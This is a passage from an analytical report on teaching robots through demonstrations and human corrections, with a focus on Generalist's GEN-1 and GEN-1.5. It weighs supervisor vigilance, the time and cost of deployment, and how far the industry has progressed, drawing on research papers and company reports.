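Generalist's announcements of GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 do not describe a failure detector. Even a good detector would not replace the safety functions that limit the arm's speed and force. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone where people are nearby.

### Turning corrections into training data

When a person fixes a robot's failure, the robot can also learn from the fix. A model trained only to copy demonstrations has few examples of the situations its own mistakes create, so a small error can put the robot in an unfamiliar position where it makes a larger one.

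In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task. An expert supplies the right action for each situation the model got into, and the model trains again on the old and new data together. This cycle repeats. If a copying model errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as εT². With DAgger it grows roughly as εT, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single mistake. For a ten-second task with 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, εT² is 1,000, so almost every step could go wrong, while εT is 1.

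Nobody can label 100 commands per second by hand, so in a later version a person watches the robot and takes control only when it goes wrong. The recording of that intervention becomes the new data. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, combines such corrections with reinforcement learning. The robot makes some attempts alone and others with an expert teleoperator ready to take over. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and a second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.

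That prediction shows which movements helped. If it falls from 100 remaining steps to 30 after the robot has taken 50, the robot has saved 20 steps. The researchers label movements that do well on this measure as positive and the rest as negative, and they always label a person's corrections as positive. The model trains on all the data with the labels attached, so failed attempts are useful too. When the robot is working, the model receives the label "positive" as part of its input, so it produces the better kind of movement.

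With this method, the robot more than doubled its successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failures fell by about half. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight. But corrections caused only part of the improvement. When the robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, learning from its own attempts, its output still rose by 50% over two rounds. In another test without corrections, it learned over two rounds of 600 attempts to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time.

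Amin and colleagues explain that corrections alone are not enough because taking over disrupts the attempt, even experts intervene inconsistently, and an intervention can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself.

The practice takes far longer than any demonstration in Generalist's work. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time, including up to 60 with an expert watching. Output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

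GEN-1.5 might need less, since it can learn from a few minutes of data. At a 59% success rate and 300 attempts an hour, it would fail about 60 times in half an hour. Correcting each failure would give its supervisors more examples than the 50 demonstrations behind its 83% average. Nobody has published a test of whether ten gradient steps on corrections work better than ten on ordinary demonstrations. New corrections become scarcer as the robot improves, because at 99% success it fails only once every 20 minutes. Someone also has to test and approve the corrected model again.

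### Paying attention for hours

When a demonstration takes seconds, most of the remaining human work is judging and correcting. It can be hard to judge when to step in. Gu and colleagues had annotators watch videos of failed attempts and mark the moment when they would have taken over. This was easy when an object broke. But a robot that freezes may start moving again, and one that keeps missing an object may catch it on the next try, so the annotators waited a few seconds or a few tries before calling these failures. A supervisor has to decide how long to wait while the robot is working.

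People are also bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report when it jumped twice as far, which it did 12 times every half hour. They missed about one in six jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. A robot with a 99% success rate fails even less often, only three times an hour, though a dropped box is easier to see than a longer jump.

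Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied overreliance on automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They noticed 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the faults it missed. A remote operator who is helping one robot while others keep working is in much the same position as the people who also had to fly.

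A detector can watch for failures in supervisors' place, but if nearly nine in ten of its alarms are false, as in the 99% example, supervisors may learn to dismiss them without looking. An employer could check for this by occasionally mixing recordings of real failures into the camera feeds and counting how many the supervisors catch. Supervisors would also see failures more often.

Much less is known about the people who do this work for robots. The research papers mainly describe their jobs. Teleoperators step in, raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, and others put the objects back for the next attempt. Knowing how many robots each person watches, how long their shifts last and how many failures they miss would help more than the success rate in judging whether one person can cover ten robots.

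## The time and cost of putting a newly taught robot to work

When Generalist released GEN-1.5, it claimed that showing a robot what to do makes the robot useful in "seconds, not months" and lets "anyone" work with it. The months are the time experts used to spend programming a robot. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, similarly reports that industrial and warehouse robots often needed weeks or months of on-site programming before they did even one task well.

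The comparison between months and seconds is uneven because it sets the time until a robot did its job against the time until a robot makes its first attempt. In Generalist's tests, that attempt succeeded 59% of the time. A fair comparison would measure both times from when a company chooses a job for the robot until the robot does that job day after day.

### From choosing a job to steady production

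| Stage | What people do | Does a shorter demonstration shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the job | Check volumes, product variety and the cost of mistakes | Sometimes, because a prompt allows a quick trial |
| Getting the hardware | Order and ship the arms, grippers and cameras | No |
| Installing | Mount the arms, connect power, network and nearby machines, fit safety equipment | No |
| Recording the task | Demonstrate it | Yes, from an hour to seconds or minutes |
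| Training | Fine-tune the model | Yes, to a few gradient steps or none |
| Testing | Run and score rollouts | No |
| Approving | Set limits and sign off | Hardly |
| Fixing failures | Find them, record more data, test again | Partly, because new recordings take less time but finding the failures does not |
| Starting production | Raise the speed with a person nearby | No |
| Changing the product | Repeat the stages from recording to production | Yes, for recording and training |

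A short demonstration can even lengthen the later stages. If the robot learns less from it, people spend more time finding and fixing failures, and someone has to stay near the robot for longer.

### A trade show, a metal part and a tablet factory

Generalist agreed to show GEN-0 at the March 2026 GTC conference only about a month ahead. The new robot was packing boxes two days after it reached Boston. Generalist then shipped it to San Francisco, where it packed its first box within a day of arriving. The team spent three full working days on final preparation before sending it to the show. There they unpacked it and switched it on, and it worked as well as it had in the office.

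That is about six days of work, plus shipping. Generalist does not say how much of that time went into recording demonstrations. Even if a single clip had replaced all the recording, the engineers would still have had to set up the robot and check that it could pack close-fitting boxes without crumpling the paper. But the trained robot needed no new data when it was moved to an unfamiliar hall, which supports the idea that robots will one day work as soon as they arrive.

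*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) announces a test version of the company's API, a service through which other companies can adapt its models. A developer uploads recordings of demonstrations, fine-tunes a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and runs it over the internet. The developer then tests the model on the robot, uses the failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next, and repeats the process. One early user, Almond, did this for four days to get its two-armed robot, Axol, to remove rough edges from spacers used in Axol itself.

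One-clip teaching would shorten the first step of each round. But developers need the loop because the first recordings leave out some situations. Physical Intelligence mentions an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Developers often learn which situations are missing only by watching the robot fail in them.

Putting a robot to work in a factory can take much longer. The Chinese company AgiBot brought its Genie G2 robot to Longcheer's factory in Nanchang for stress tests in December 2025, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). By May 2026, eight of the robots covered a whole section of tablet inspection. In between, AgiBot announced that simulation had cut on-site debugging from months to 36 hours, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous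 factory operation* (2026). That figure can be consistent with the longer timeline because debugging is only one part of a project that took about five months.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose it takes I hours to install a robot, D hours to record the task data and T hours to test the result. If a shorter demonstration cuts D to d, the share of the total time that it saves is

(D − d) / (I + D + T)

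The figures below are illustrative and based on three assumptions: installation takes 16 hours, testing takes one hour, and the robot is equally reliable however people teach it. The 34-hour figure is a rough estimate of the data used per set of tasks to get GEN-0's best results.

| Situation | Recording before and after | Total before | Total after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot | 34 hours to 1 hour | 51 hours | 18 hours | 65% |
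| New robot | 1 hour to 12 seconds | 18 hours | 17 hours | 6% |
| Installed robot that changes task | 1 hour to 12 seconds | 2 hours | 1 hour | 50% |

GEN-1 achieved most of the possible saving on a new robot by cutting recording to an hour. Eliminating that hour would barely change the total for a new robot, but would halve the work on one that is already in place.

These totals leave out the computing time for fine-tuning, which a prompt avoids. Generalist has not published how long GEN-1's fine-tuning takes. If it ran overnight for ten hours, as Andrew Barry's training run for the hose task may have done, a prompt would cut the time for a task change from 12 hours to one, and the total for the new robot from 28 hours to 17.

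However, a factory that knows its schedule can do much of this in advance. A spare robot can record the next task while the first one finishes the current job, and the training happens on computers elsewhere. The production line then stops only for the test, which takes an hour with either method. Fast teaching helps more when a change is unexpected, such as a supplier sending a different box.

The assumption of equal reliability is also optimistic. A robot that succeeds 59% of the time will not pass a test that requires 99%. A prompt that isn't good enough therefore saves no time by itself, because the operator still has to record more data and test again.

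### Who gains most and least

A company gains most from faster teaching if it often has to teach tasks that are new to the robot. If a factory makes a different product every eight-hour shift, and each change adds two hours of recording and testing, the robot spends 20% of its time on changes. Cutting each change to one hour reduces that to 11%. For a robot that does one job for 6,000 hours, the same saving reduces the share from 0.03% to about 0.02%.

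Fast teaching is most useful at sites that keep receiving things they have not handled before, such as a repair shop, a returns department or a company that packs goods for many clients. A factory that rotates among ten familiar products benefits less, because it has to teach the robot each product only once and can then reload the saved clip or fine-tuned weights.

Electronics factories have to keep changing their test fixtures and procedures because new phone models come out so often. AgiBot says retraining its robot for such a change takes at most four hours. The company's release, carried by AAP, puts peak output at 310 units an hour, so a line that stopped for four hours would lose up to 1,240 units. If a few minutes of data were enough to retrain the robot to the same reliability, the factory could still make most of those units.

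A robot needs 299 rollouts without a failure to show 99% reliability, which is more than the whole job if a customer wants only 100 boxes. For a run that short, it makes more sense to let the robot start on the real boxes while a person watches, and to count those attempts as the test. At a 59% success rate, though, that person would have to handle about 41 of the boxes.

The sites with the most variety may also be the ones where robots pay for themselves most slowly. Podcast Pipeline (2025) summarizes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which ten parcel-moving robots do the work of 23 people and break even after about a year. Eleven robots picking a wide mix of online orders do the work of nine people and take three and a half years to break even. These estimates date from July 2025 and come from a secondary summary, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that faster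 teaching alone would not make robots attractive for order picking, because they also have to work faster.

### A prompt as a cheap trial

Generalist presents prompting as a quick way to reach a base level of performance, which people can then refine. This is a good reason to use it even for a job that will eventually need an hour of data.

Suppose a company has ten candidate tasks. Recording an hour of robot data for each would take ten hours. Instead, an operator could spend ten minutes on each task, recording a clip or two and watching the robot make ten attempts, and then record an hour of data for only the best three. That would take four hours and 40 minutes.

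Some problems the operator finds have little to do with the model. The gripper may be too wide for the part, the hole the part goes into may be out of the cameras' view, or the arm may not reach the shelf. It is much better to find these problems in the first ten minutes than after an hour of recording.

The success rate from such a trial is harder to use. At a true rate of 59%, ten attempts will produce between four and eight successes about 90% of the time, so small differences between tasks aren't meaningful. A failed prompt also doesn't show that the task is unteachable, because fine-tuned skills are less brittle than prompted ones. Repeated success from one clip is therefore more informative than complete failure.

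The trial would be most valuable if the tasks a robot does well from a prompt were also the ones it does best after an hour of data. Generalist could check this by prompting GEN-1.5 on 20 tasks, recording an hour of data for each, and comparing how the tasks rank under the two methods. It has not published such a comparison. If the rankings were unrelated, prompting would still expose hardware problems but would not help in choosing among the remaining tasks.

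### Where general-purpose robots already work

In February 2026, two months before GEN-1, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 robot tasks for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They placed each task in one of five stages, from early research to production deployment. Tasks that mainly require navigation were furthest ahead, with food delivery in pilot use and underwater inspection in full commercial use. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production. The table shows seven of these 11.

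| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Example of hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | $300,000–500,000 for a robot that unloads boxes |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | 95% in a one-hour demonstration | About 4 times slower than a person | Not given |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items | 5–20 times slower for clothes | $130,000 |
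| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow | $40,000–130,000 |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in the lab | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3–5 times slower | Not given |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in the lab | Not given | Within twice a person's time | $13,500 |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | About 60% of human speed for grilling | Not given |

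The stage a task has reached depends on how varied the work is. Dyna Robotics, for example, had a robot fold more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were acceptable. But towels are much more alike than the clothes in a family's laundry basket, which is why Rivière and Denain still placed laundry at the lab stage.

Newer results are better, especially in factories. At Longcheer in June 2026, eight AgiBot robots completed 64,828 tasks in six days with a reported success rate of 99.99%, which implies six or seven failures. They loaded and unloaded test machines and sorted good tablets from defective ones. Gasgoo notes that AgiBot has not fully disclosed how long the robots took to recover from faults or how many engineers supported them. Google DeepMind's trial at Mercedes-Benz reached a 96% success rate on car parts.

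In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior did so in 9%. The gain is large, but the robots are still too unreliable for most owners to leave them alone with the housework.

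Between these extremes, some robots work for paying customers with a person available to help. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence's model ran a laundry-folding robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners that worked by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% is about 38 minutes. Weave, which makes the robot, explained in a post by Physical Intelligence that remote specialists step in when a fold isn't presentable.

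AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). This total is a poor measure of factory work, because the company also sells robots for cleaning, security patrols and guiding visitors.

### Whether task data was the bottleneck

Rivière and Denain say that the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, and that most robot demos do not show it. Before GEN-1, data for one task could be a serious expense. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. A messier version took 3,000 demonstrations, and the success rate was 40%.

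In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the creator of a set of household challenges for robots told Scientific American that somebody usually teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times before training starts. A small workshop would not do that for a job that lasts a week. On this view, faster teaching matters because robots could then be used for work that nobody would have considered automating, which a calculation of hours saved on existing projects leaves out.

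Nomagic, a Polish-American warehouse robot company, disagrees and sees reliability as the hard part. Its chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, told Kahn that current training methods can reach about 80% accuracy on a fairly wide range of tasks, but that 80% is basically useless in a real warehouse. He said the economics often collapse if a person has to step in even once an hour. At 300 attempts an hour, one intervention an hour corresponds to a success rate of 99.7%. The 83% that GEN-1.5 reached after five minutes of data would mean 51 interventions an hour.

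Nomagic surrounds its new model with older, conventional software that catches errors and enforces safety. The company first used the model at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, in the situations where robots most often got stuck, and says the model roughly halved the interventions the robots caused. That improvement came from working on rare failures at sites where robots already operated, with data from millions of picks a month.

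Other companies see the difficulty in installation and upkeep. Formic rents robots to American factories for a monthly fee that covers maintenance and software, with no upfront payment. In *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks* (Dina, 2026), its chief executive, Saman Farid, calls building a capable robot and making it productive in a factory "two very different challenges". General Robotics says its software automates much of the engineering and sets up a robot in hours instead of a month (Bishop, 2026, *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets, says its AI has cut robot setup*). Network connection problems, which demonstrations can't fix, affected some users of Physical Intelligence's API.

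Each of these companies, including Generalist, sells a solution to the problem it considers most important, so prices are a more neutral guide to which problem matters most. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, an hour of recording adds less than 1% to the cost of even the $13,500 robot in the table. Task data was expensive when it took thousands of demonstrations, but when one hour is enough, it makes more sense for most permanent installations to spend another hour on reliability than to try to eliminate the hour of recording.

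The argument for Generalist's approach is stronger when the task changes every day. At an hour each, a hundred new tasks a year would require 100 hours of recording on a robot that is already paid for, and each delay could stop a production line. Even then, the faster method has to be reliable enough for the job.

### Who has used Generalist's models, and whether anyone can

Generalist AI has not named a business that uses GEN-1 or GEN-1.5 in production. When it released GEN-1, the company said the model performed some tasks well enough to be commercially useful, but it did not name its early-access partners. In its June funding announcement, it wrote that "data from real businesses" was helping to improve its models, but it did not name those businesses.

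Elite Robots (2026), a maker of robot arms, announced that it had worked with Generalist on GEN-1 as a hardware supplier for data collection and testing. Warehouse Tech Navigator, an industry news aggregator, mentions GEN-1 packing plastic mailing bags in "real warehouse deployments". It does not identify the warehouse, so this is weak evidence of regular commercial use.

The research firm Sacra describes Generalist's early contracts as custom integration projects, in which Generalist works with a customer to define and validate a job before production starts. Sacra thinks customers probably pay pilot fees and then sign a deployment contract.

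The claim about "anyone" is most plausible for the recording. A worker who packs phones all day can probably demonstrate the task better than an engineer, and needs no programming to do so. But a good demonstration for a person may be a poor one for a robot, for example if the worker's hand blocks the camera. Generalist could test this by having packers and its own engineers record clips of the same ten tasks and comparing the robot's success rates. The other stages still need someone who can install the robot, judge the test results and decide whether it is safe to run.
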